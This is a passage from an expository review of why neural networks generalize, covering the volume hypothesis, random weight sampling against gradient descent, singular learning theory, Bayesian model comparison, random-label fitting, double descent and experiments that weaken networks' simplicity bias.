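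Recent evidence suggests that language models also grow more complex as they train. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which other weights give similar behavior. The negative logarithm of this volume is roughly the number of bits needed to specify weights that behave this way. They found that this number rises as a language model trains, and that networks that overfit and predict badly occupy smaller regions. The rise supports growth in complexity, but it does not show which patterns the model learned first, so it does not confirm the order found in the earlier experiments.

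Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can reverse part of that order. They fit the training examples long before they predict new ones accurately, a pattern called grokking, so they memorize before they learn the general rule.

Learning simple patterns first also doesn't guarantee a simple final function. A network trained until it fits random labels, for example, has learned the noise as well. The order affects the final function mainly when training stops early, or when the patterns learned first already fit every example, leaving no error for later ones to correct.

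### Training as random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed that training adds little to the preference already present in networks with random weights. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each training step. They compared how often SGD returned a function with how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. If the two frequencies matched exactly, a function that random weights produced four times as often as another would also result from training four times as often. The two were closely correlated, and the researchers concluded that the preference comes mainly from the network's design.

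Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks that does not apply to practical ones. Mingard also limits the claim in his later thesis, arguing that optimizers approximate Bayesian sampling in wide networks, but not when feature learning occurs, meaning that training changes how the network's internal layers represent the inputs.

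In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed a related idea, the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict well occupy much more volume than those that predict badly. If so, gradient descent would need no special preference to find good solutions. Chiang and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by using an altered loss to train small networks that fit 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary SGD did not find such solutions.

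### Random guessing against gradient descent

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to draw random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly, and then measure its accuracy on new examples. Chiang and colleagues did this and found that, with few training examples, the randomly drawn networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced this result to SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard scheme that adjusts the starting weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

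Larger weights only scale up a ReLU network's output, so their scale made no difference to guessing, but it does affect SGD. When outputs are large, the loss and its gradient are close to zero once the network classifies every example correctly, so training nearly stops while the margins are still small.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing, which already fit the training data perfectly. Further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. They conclude that the better solutions occupy only a small part of the space of perfect fits, and that SGD favors them.

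The effects of network size only partly fit this account. Wider layers improved results with SGD but left results with guessing mostly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made results worse with guessing, and worse or no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps guessing, but they compared networks at equal values of a rescaled loss, and Peleg and Hein show that a different rescaling reverses that result.

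These tests are small because guessing takes so many tries. Random answers to 32 two-class examples are all correct about once in 4.3 billion tries. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 training images for digits and 24 for CIFAR10 photographs.

Methods that physicists use to simulate molecules can explore weight space without guessing weights at random. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among the weights with no training errors, those with the largest volume had very high test accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks with between 40 and 2,500 training examples. They estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test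 performance. At equal training loss, the largest-volume networks generally matched or beat networks trained with SGD on test performance, although in one task this advantage disappeared at a width of 1,000.

The disagreement with Peleg and Hein may come partly from which networks each group sampled. Peleg and Hein's guessing method accepted any network that got the training examples right, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues bounded the weights and compared networks at equal loss. When weights are bounded, a very low loss requires clear margins, so their random networks may already have had the property that Peleg and Hein attribute to SGD.

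### Counting networks at each accuracy

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the tests disagreed because of the size of their training sets. They compared random sampling with gradient descent on 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Guessing is impractical at these sizes, because random labels for even 30 images would all be correct only once in 10^30 tries.

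They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. The base network had a layer of six image filters, a layer of 64 units and ten outputs, with a total of 75,958 weights. A deeper version added a second layer of filters, for 76,282 weights, and a wider version used 128 units instead of 64, for 151,862 weights. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing.

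Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Pakman and colleagues estimated it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings that works as follows:

1. Start from some weight setting, with g set to 1 for every combination of A and Q.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine in these experiments) and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
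3. Move to the new setting with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. The walk thus favors combinations that have seemed rare so far.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e (about 2.72).
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

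A combination that many settings share comes up often, so its g must grow large before the visits even out. By the end, g is approximately proportional to the true counts. To save time, the researchers ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange settings. They examined only a limited range around the most common test accuracy, but the slowest run still took 645 hours.

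The number of settings that fit every training image peaks at one test accuracy and falls so steeply on either side that a random draw from these settings would almost certainly land near the peak. The table gives the test accuracy at the peak and the average results of two gradient methods adapted to binary weights. Full gradient descent (GD) uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses small batches.

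| Images | Training images | Network | Random sampling (%) | GD (%) | SGD (%) | GD's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| MNIST | 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 28.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 8.3 |
| MNIST | 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 15.4 |
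| MNIST | 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 | 21.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | Wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 27.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Base | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Deeper | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 11.3 |
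| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | Wider | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Base | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Deeper | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | Wider | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 11.5 |

GD's lead over random sampling falls from 21–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600, though for the deeper network on MNIST it rises again between 300 and 600 images. As the data grow, the accuracies of the networks that fit also cluster more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the preference added by training matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

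Some of the decline in GD's advantage may only reflect that there is less room for improvement at high accuracy. With the base network on MNIST, GD made 42% fewer errors than random sampling with 30 images and 54% fewer with 600. This percentage reduction grew with more images for all three networks on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

Dataset size is therefore a plausible but incomplete explanation of the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues' smallest training set had 40 examples, barely more than Peleg and Hein's 32. Random sampling also never caught up with gradient descent in the new experiments, so the claim that it eventually would is an extrapolation. Binary weights cannot grow or shrink, which removes one of the main ways gradient descent can favor some solutions over others. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale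 training. Their experiments used at most about 150,000 weights and 600 images, so they give little indication of how large the remaining advantage would be in a modern language model.

### Why more data should help random sampling

A theorem for networks with continuous weights gives one reason to expect random sampling to improve with more data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network with W units per layer and D layers, whose weights someone draws uniformly from all those in a bounded range that fit the training data. Suppose a smaller network, with w units per layer and d layers, can closely approximate the target function. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong by more than a small tolerance is at most about

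w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples. (This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights.

The proof counts the ways a large network can contain the small one. Many of the large network's weights can vary without changing the output much, so good solutions occupy a large volume. If n is smaller than the numerator, the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the poor results of random sampling on 30 images. The theorem assumes that a small network can describe the target, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent does better than a random draw.

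More data also changes which solutions have a large volume. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) ask why training on a small dataset never finds the better solutions that training on a large one does. The volume hypothesis suggests that those solutions also fit the small dataset, but have less volume than other solutions that fit it. Similarly, Peleg and Hein's narrowest network predicted well after training on 400 images, so good weights existed, but SGD did not find them with only a few images.

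Training can also lead to a worse solution than the typical one. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks trained on modular arithmetic using AdamW, a common optimizer that includes weight decay, to networks sampled from high-volume regions of weight space. Once both kinds of network could do the task, they had to memorize new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The trained networks were more fragile even though they were simpler by one measure. Their weight matrices had a lower effective rank, meaning that they relied on fewer independent patterns.

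### Step size and weight decay

Large training steps can also create a preference for flat minima, where the loss rises slowly. Near a minimum where the loss rises as ½cw², a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηc|. If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step and training can't settle there. Large steps therefore rule out sharp minima. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that attributes gradient descent's preference for flat minima to instabilities of this kind.

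A flat minimum does not always compute a simpler function than a sharp one. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and the correct value of uv is 1. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the largest curvature at a solution is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, training can settle only where the curvature is at most 20, so it can settle at the first solution but not at the second, even though both compute the same function.

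Weight decay makes a preference for small weights explicit by adding a penalty to the loss. In the first two-weight model, training from (4, 0) without a penalty ended at (4.2, 0.4). When a penalty of 0.05 × (w₁² + w₂²) is added to a loss of half the squared error, training ends at about (0.98, 1.96) from any starting point. The fit is slightly worse, with an output of 4.9 instead of 5. In the squared model, the same penalty on u₁ and u₂ is a penalty on w₁ + w₂, which favors the one-weight solution. Which solutions count as simple under weight decay therefore depends on the architecture. In the restricted network where the smallest norm equals the length of the shortest formula, Mingard found that weight decay strengthened the preference for short formulas and significantly improved generalization.

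### The dispute over singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models in which many weight settings give the same function. Some popular accounts have presented it as an explanation of why neural networks prefer simple functions. Its central quantity describes how the volume V of weights within ε of the lowest possible loss shrinks as ε gets smaller. Up to a logarithmic factor,

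V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means more volume when ε is small. For example, the weights whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum extend 0.01 to either side if the loss is w², but 0.1 if it is w⁴. A comment on beren's *Thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* describes much of the theory as an analysis of this scaling. Given enough data, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on regions with a small λ among those that fit equally well.

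Critics object that λ depends on the shape of the loss, which need not reflect how simple the function is. The small example with three yes-or-no inputs illustrates this. Suppose the data source only ever produces the five rows the learner has seen. Any network that can fit them can be given a fixed final stage that leaves the output alone on those rows and reverses it on the other three. Every weight setting has the same loss as before, so every volume and every λ is unchanged. But weights that used to compute "a and c" now compute "c and (b or not a)", which takes three operations instead of one. If a small λ went with short formulas before the change, it can go with longer ones afterward.

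Defenders of the theory accept this point but consider such constructions unusual. Both they and the critics expect a small λ to go with low Kolmogorov complexity in real networks. They also agree that the theory helps explain how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all, but does not yet explain why neural networks generalize on real data. They still disagree about where to look for that explanation. The critics favor studying the parameter-function map directly, while defenders think that reducing the problem to quantities such as λ is already progress.

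The volume hypothesis has a similar weakness. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a function generalizes depends on the source of the new examples, not only on the weights and training data. In the small example, the added final stage could turn correct predictions on the three unseen rows into wrong ones without changing any volume. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of a bias toward simple functions, not as a separate explanation.

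## When fit to the data decides, and when it cannot

In Bayes' rule, a preference for simple functions enters through the prior, and fit to the data enters through the likelihood. One could argue that only fit matters in practice, because evidence accumulates while the prior stays the same. A commenter on the online post *Against Occam’s Razor* argues that evidence very quickly overwhelms any prior that isn't extreme, so for most purposes a prior that treats all hypotheses as equally likely works about as well as one that favors simple ones. The post itself denies that the simplicity prior is special among priors.

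### How quickly evidence overtakes a head start

Suppose that hypotheses A and B each assign probabilities to the possible outputs, and that A's description is ΔK bits shorter. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, A starts out 2^ΔK times as probable as B. Each new example multiplies these odds by the probability A gave to the observed output, divided by the probability B gave to it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If B gains d bits per example on average, then after n independent examples

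log₂ [P(A | S) / P(B | S)] ≈ ΔK − nd

The odds are even when n = ΔK/d, and after that B is ahead.

With a head start of 40 bits, A begins about a trillion times as probable as B. A gain of 0.1 bits per example means that B typically gives the observed output a probability about 7% higher than A does. This would happen, for example, if an event occurred 68% of the time, B predicted it with a probability of 68%, and A predicted it with a probability of 50%. B would catch up after about 400 examples. After 300 examples, A would still be about 1,000 times as probable, and after 500, B would be. (These are averages. In this example, luck typically moves the crossover by about 100 examples either way.)

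The number of examples needed grows with the number of bits, not with the odds. An 80-bit advantage makes A about a trillion trillion times as probable as B at the outset, but B needs only 800 examples to catch up. The choice of programming language matters less for the same reason. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes each description length by at most a constant C, so it changes ΔK by at most 2C and moves the crossover by at most 2C/d examples. If a prior favored a complicated hypothesis by 40 bits, a simpler hypothesis that fit better would overcome that advantage just as quickly.

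The prior can't be completely neutral, though. Another commenter on the post points out that if someone lists infinitely many hypotheses in any order, their probabilities must still add up to one, so the hypotheses far enough down the list have almost no probability between them. Any prior therefore gives very little weight to sufficiently complicated hypotheses. This is a weak constraint because, as a reply notes, people can only write down finitely many hypotheses, and a prior can favor the complicated ones among those as strongly as one likes.

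The fit argument fails if d is zero. If A and B fit every example equally well, A's head start never shrinks. In the example with three yes-or-no inputs, the simplicity prior made the rule that copies c four times as probable as "all three inputs are 1", and that rule would still be four times as probable after a million repetitions of the five rows seen.

A very small d has nearly the same effect. If B does better on only one example in 1,000, and gains one bit each time, it needs about 40,000 examples to overcome a 40-bit head start. This is one reason a simple rule based on a misleading cue can last a long time.

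### Averaging fit over a model's settings

A model with adjustable settings contains many hypotheses at once. Its best setting fits at least as well as that of any more restricted version, so it may seem that only a separate preference for simplicity could ever favor the restricted version. Bayesian model comparison avoids this by using a model's average fit instead of its best fit. The average is called the marginal likelihood:

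P(S | M) = sum over settings θ of P(S | θ) × P(θ | M)

Here M is the model and P(θ | M) is its prior over settings. For settings that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

For instance, suppose one model says that a coin is fair, and another says that it has some unknown probability p of landing heads, with all values of p equally likely in advance. The fair-coin model gives every exact sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. The unknown-bias model gives a sequence with h heads the average of p^h × (1 − p)^(10−h) over all p, which is

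1 / (11 × number of sequences with h heads)

There are 252 sequences with five heads, so each has a probability of 1/2772 under the unknown-bias model. Each is therefore 2772/1024, or about 2.7, times as probable under the fair coin. There are only ten sequences with nine heads, so each has a probability of 1/110 under the unknown-bias model, which is about 9.3 times its probability under the fair coin.

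| Heads in 10 tosses | Best single value of p against the fair coin | Average over all p against the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tied | Fair coin ahead, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | Best p ahead, 1.2 to 1 | Fair coin ahead, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | Best p ahead, 2.3 to 1 | Fair coin ahead, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | Best p ahead, 6.9 to 1 | Unknown bias ahead, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | Best p ahead, 39.7 to 1 | Unknown bias ahead, 9.3 to 1 |
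| 10 | Best p ahead, 1,024 to 1 | Unknown bias ahead, 93 to 1 |

The flexible model does worse on balanced sequences because its probabilities also have to add up to one. It gives lopsided sequences more probability than the fair coin does, which leaves less for balanced ones. Even if both models start with a prior probability of 50%, so that the prior doesn't favor the simpler one, the fair coin has a probability of 73% after five heads in ten flips.

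This penalty grows more slowly than the benefit of a real improvement in fit. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the fair coin is favored over a coin of unknown bias by only about 25 to 1. After 600 heads, the best value of p leads the fair coin by 29 bits, and averaging over all values of p reduces that lead by fewer than five bits.

The result still depends on the prior over settings. Suppose the second model instead spreads its probability evenly over values of p between 0.4 and 0.6. After five heads in ten flips, the fair coin's lead shrinks from 2.7 to 1 to about 1.07 to 1, and after nine heads, the second model's lead shrinks from 9.3 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. Both versions of the second model have one adjustable setting, so the size of the penalty depends on how the model spreads its probability, not on how many settings it has.

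For a neural network and data without noise, every weight setting has a likelihood of 1 or 0, so the marginal likelihood is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior fit every example. In many common designs, random weights are already more likely to produce simple functions, so a comparison with no simplicity prior over the designs can still contain one inside each design. The marginal likelihood also applies only to whole models, so it can't be used to choose between two functions in the same network that both fit perfectly.

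### Networks that fit random labels

Whether trained networks face this kind of tie depends on how flexible they are. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested their flexibility by training standard image networks twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once on random labels. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can only memorize them.

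The table gives their results for CIFAR10, which has ten classes, so guessing is right about 10% of the time. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks. In the other two, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The researchers turned off weight decay and other explicit regularizers, which are meant to discourage complicated solutions.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
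|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fit the true training labels perfectly, yet their accuracy on new images ranged from about 51% to 86%. Fit to the training data therefore cannot explain the difference.

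The result also held for larger images, in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy there on random labels. On CIFAR10, networks could also fit images made of random noise. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

The experiment supports the fit argument in one respect. Random labels for CIFAR10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information, so almost any function that fits them all needs a description at least roughly that long, even for someone who already has the images. The networks fit the labels, so any simplicity bias they had did not stop training from finding a complicated function.

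But the same flexibility means that a perfect fit to true labels guarantees little. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, and the networks fit the training set perfectly whatever the fraction. Suppose half the images keep their true labels and the rest get random ones. The trained network then fits the true half perfectly but gives the wrong class for about 90% of the other half. On the true half, this function is indistinguishable from one that classifies every image correctly. Ordinary training on the true half alone finds a much better function, so something other than fit must determine which function training finds.

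Explicit regularizers do not seem to be the main influence on generalization. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such techniques help but are not necessary for good generalization. They point instead to implicit regularization from the training algorithm, such as SGD's tendency to find small-norm solutions in linear models.

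### Double descent

The traditional view in statistics was that making a model larger first improves its predictions, because it can capture more of the real pattern, and then worsens them, because it also fits the noise (overfitting). A plot of test error against model size should therefore be U-shaped. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this plot to models large enough to fit every training example and found that the error fell a second time. They named this pattern double descent.

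Their clearest example used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The model added up N waves with random frequencies and directions, and the researchers fitted only the strength of each wave. As N increased, test error followed the traditional U, falling and then rising to a peak at N = 10,000. This was the smallest model that could fit all 10,000 examples exactly, and it could not classify new digits at all. With more waves, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. A model equivalent to infinitely many waves did better than any finite one.

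Every model beyond the peak had zero training error, so the improvement could not come from a better fit. Infinitely many combinations of wave strengths fit the data, and the researchers chose the one with the smallest norm. More waves allow a smaller norm, just as using both inputs instead of one lowered the norm from 5 to about 2.24 in the earlier two-weight model. Belkin and colleagues give a similar example with ten data points and random ReLU units. Going from 40 to 4,000 units lowered the norm, adjusted for the number of units, from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

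They found the same general pattern in a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. Because each digit has ten outputs to fit, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. They did not impose the smallest norm here, but they suggest that SGD may favor small norms by itself.

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* cites double descent as evidence that predictions can be robust without an explicit preference for simple models. But in the wave experiment, the researchers chose the smallest-norm solution themselves. The experiment shows that a learner does not need a preference for few parameters, but not that it can do without any preference at all.

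### The dispute over counting parameters

Later work questioned whether double descent contradicts the traditional U. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments that did not use trained neural networks. One of them involved decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average output in each group. Belkin and colleagues had first added leaves to a single tree. When the tree could not usefully grow any further, they averaged the predictions of more and more trees. Both steps add parameters, but adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gave either the usual U-shaped error curve or one that fell and then leveled off. Adding trees only lowered the error when the number of leaves stayed the same. The second descent appeared exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and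 switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

In the wave model, each new wave up to N = 10,000 adds another quantity that the model can fit to the labels. Beyond that, the smallest-norm solution still fits only 10,000 independent quantities, and extra waves just improve the set of patterns it can combine.

Curth and colleagues propose replacing the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each prediction in these models is a weighted sum of the training outputs. For each new input, they square the weights and add up the squares. They then average these sums over the new inputs and multiply by the number of training examples, n. If a prediction is the average of the k nearest training outputs, each weight is 1/k and the effective number is n/k. With 10,000 examples, it is 10,000 for k = 1 and 100 for k = 100. Averaging more trees also spreads the weights over more examples,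 so the effective number falls as the raw parameter count rises. The error curves became U-shaped again when plotted against the effective number.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that measures of this kind are in effect defined through the error on new examples. For a model whose weights do not depend on the training outputs, the sum of squared weights determines how much noise in those outputs changes the predictions. Those changes are part of the error on new examples, so it would not be very surprising if the measure tracked that error. Allerbo and Schön propose instead to measure how similar a model's internal features are for different inputs.

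Raw parameter counts are not a safe alternative. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, but unlimited capacity. For any number of suitably chosen points, and any assignment of positive and negative signs to them, some value of α gives the curve those signs at those points.

It is unclear how far the criticism applies to deep networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately left out. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because of common practices such as stopping training early. The peak is therefore a poor guide to how large a modern model should be. But relabeling the horizontal axis does not change the training errors.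 The wave models beyond the peak still fit the training data equally well and predict with very different accuracy.

### Using held-out examples

Defenders of the fit argument could reply that ties are easy to break by holding back some examples and choosing the function that predicts them best. This standard practice works because the held-out examples are new data on which the candidates differ, so d is no longer zero.

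Held-out examples cannot remove all the ties, however. With seven yes-or-no inputs, training on 64 of the 128 rows leaves 2^64 functions that fit. Checking these against ten held-out rows eliminates all but one in 1,024, but the 2^54 that remain differ on the other 54 rows. A researcher who compares a few trained networks on held-out data is choosing only among functions that the training method's inductive bias has already selected.

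Noise makes perfect fit even less informative. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible rule is wrong on some fraction of new examples, a function with no training errors must be wrong on at least that fraction too, however many training examples it has fit.

The fit argument therefore holds when hypotheses differ on the observed data. Enough evidence can then overcome almost any prior preference, so the effect of a simplicity prior mostly fades as data accumulates. But fit cannot rank functions that match every observed example and differ only on other inputs. Some bias must choose among those functions, and the fit argument gives no reason why it should favor simplicity.

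## What happens when the preference for simplicity is changed

When several functions fit every training example, an experimenter can change the bias that chooses among them while keeping the data the same, and see whether predictions improve. Researchers first did this with decision trees. In 1994, Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani generated every tree that fit the training data for several small problems. On many of these problems, smaller trees predicted new examples less accurately on average than slightly larger ones. Two years later, Geoffrey Webb wrote a program that added branches to finished trees without changing their performance on the training data. The larger trees were more accurate on average across a variety of common tasks. Webb's program chose the extra branches by assuming that similar examples belong to the same class, so the result supports that assumption over a preference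 for small trees and does not show that complexity helps by itself.

### Weakening the preference in one network

The same test is harder with neural networks because changing the distribution of the weights barely affects which functions a random ReLU network is likely to compute. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh units. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√N, where N is the number of units in the layer.

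The value of σ controls how the signals from two different inputs change as they pass through the layers. In the ordered regime, where σ is below 1, the signals become more alike at each layer, and a very deep network gives nearly all inputs the same output. In the chaotic regime, where σ is above 1, small differences between inputs grow, and after many layers even similar inputs can get unrelated outputs.

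In the supplement to their paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues show that as depth, width and σ all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every one of the 2^128 functions of seven yes-or-no inputs then has a probability of 2^(−128). Raising σ in a deep network therefore moves it toward having no preference among functions.

The main comparison used networks with ten layers of 40 units and σ set to 1 or 8. At σ = 1, on the border between the regimes, random weights produce each function about as often as they do in a ReLU network. The earlier results for tanh networks showed that randomly drawn functions are spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity at σ = 1 but are mostly complex at σ = 8.

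### Errors on simple and complex targets

The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The targets ranged from very simple to very complex, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made many more test errors than the other version. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both versions did poorly on very complex targets.

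At σ = 1, the function that training returned most often was typically simpler than the target. At σ = 8, the networks typically returned functions more complex than the target.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that does better than chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. The shortfall on each of those can be tiny because it is spread over many functions, about half of all functions having the maximum complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a visible shortfall in tests with five-input functions, where a trained network could do worse than random guessing on parity.

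Another five-input function in those tests has the truth table 1001 repeated eight times, so it outputs 1 whenever the last two inputs are equal. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is low, yet it never appeared in 10^8 random draws of the weights. So the preference helps when the target is one of the simple functions the network produces often.

### How strong the preference has to be

Networks with σ = 8 still favor simple functions, but Mingard and colleagues argue that the preference is too weak to offset the 2^K growth in the number of functions as complexity K increases. To offset this growth, the probability of each function has to fall about as fast as 2^(−K).

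The simplified model used earlier, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−aK), shows the effect on learning. Suppose someone keeps drawing weights until the network matches 64 of the 128 rows. The table gives the odds of getting the target function rather than any of the unrelated functions that happen to match the same rows.

| Value of a | Target of complexity 20 | Target of complexity 40 |
|---|---|---|
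| 1.2 | 160 billion to 1 | 9,700 to 1 |
| 1 | 140 billion to 1 | 130,000 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 720,000 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 to 2.4 | 1 to 9,700 |

At a = 0.6, any given simple function is still far more likely than any given complex one, but there are so many complex functions that the result is usually one of them instead of the target. Raising a above 1 barely helps with the simpler target and makes the more complex one harder to find. As before, the calculation leaves out functions that closely resemble the target, so it does not give the error rate. Mingard and colleagues also expect too strong a preference to do harm, but they were unable to strengthen it much in their networks, so their evidence is mainly about weakening it.

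The researchers also limited complexity directly by discarding every function above a chosen maximum complexity. With 100 training rows, only 2^28 functions (about 270 million) fit the data, few enough to list. When the maximum was below the target's complexity, learners typically could not fit the training data. The error was lowest when the maximum equaled the target's complexity. Raising the maximum further steadily increased the error of a learner with no other bias, but it hardly affected the network with σ = 1, which rarely returned complex functions anyway.

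A standard bound accounts for the first of these effects. If a learner picks from H functions and its choice fits m independent examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples is at most

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 17% for 2^20 functions and 45% for 2^60. It depends only on how many functions there are, so it would be the same for 2^20 very complicated ones, as Mingard and colleagues point out in their supplement. A limit on complexity improves predictions because it removes most of the candidates while keeping the target, and any other limit that did both would also improve them. For example, knowing that exactly 32 of the 128 outputs are 1 rules out all but about one function in 200 million, although many of those that remain are complex.

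### Predicting what training returns

If the initial preference causes the difference in accuracy, it should be possible to predict what training returns from the prior and the data alone. Let ε(f) be the share of all inputs on which function f is wrong. The probability that f fits m random examples is about (1 − ε(f))^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of fitting ten examples, but only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64. Averaged over training sets, Bayes' rule becomes approximately

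P(f | S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the level's total prior probability by the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions with the fewest errors at that level. They compared the results with the complexity of the functions that 1,000 trained networks returned, for both values of σ, three targets and several training-set sizes.

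The predictions captured the main trends. As the training set grew, the results concentrated around the target's complexity. Using the best 50 functions at each level instead of the single best made little difference. The likelihood term is the same for both networks, so on this account the whole difference between them comes from the prior. The test is coarse, though, because it predicts only the returned function's complexity, not which function it is. The researchers also describe the approximation as crude.

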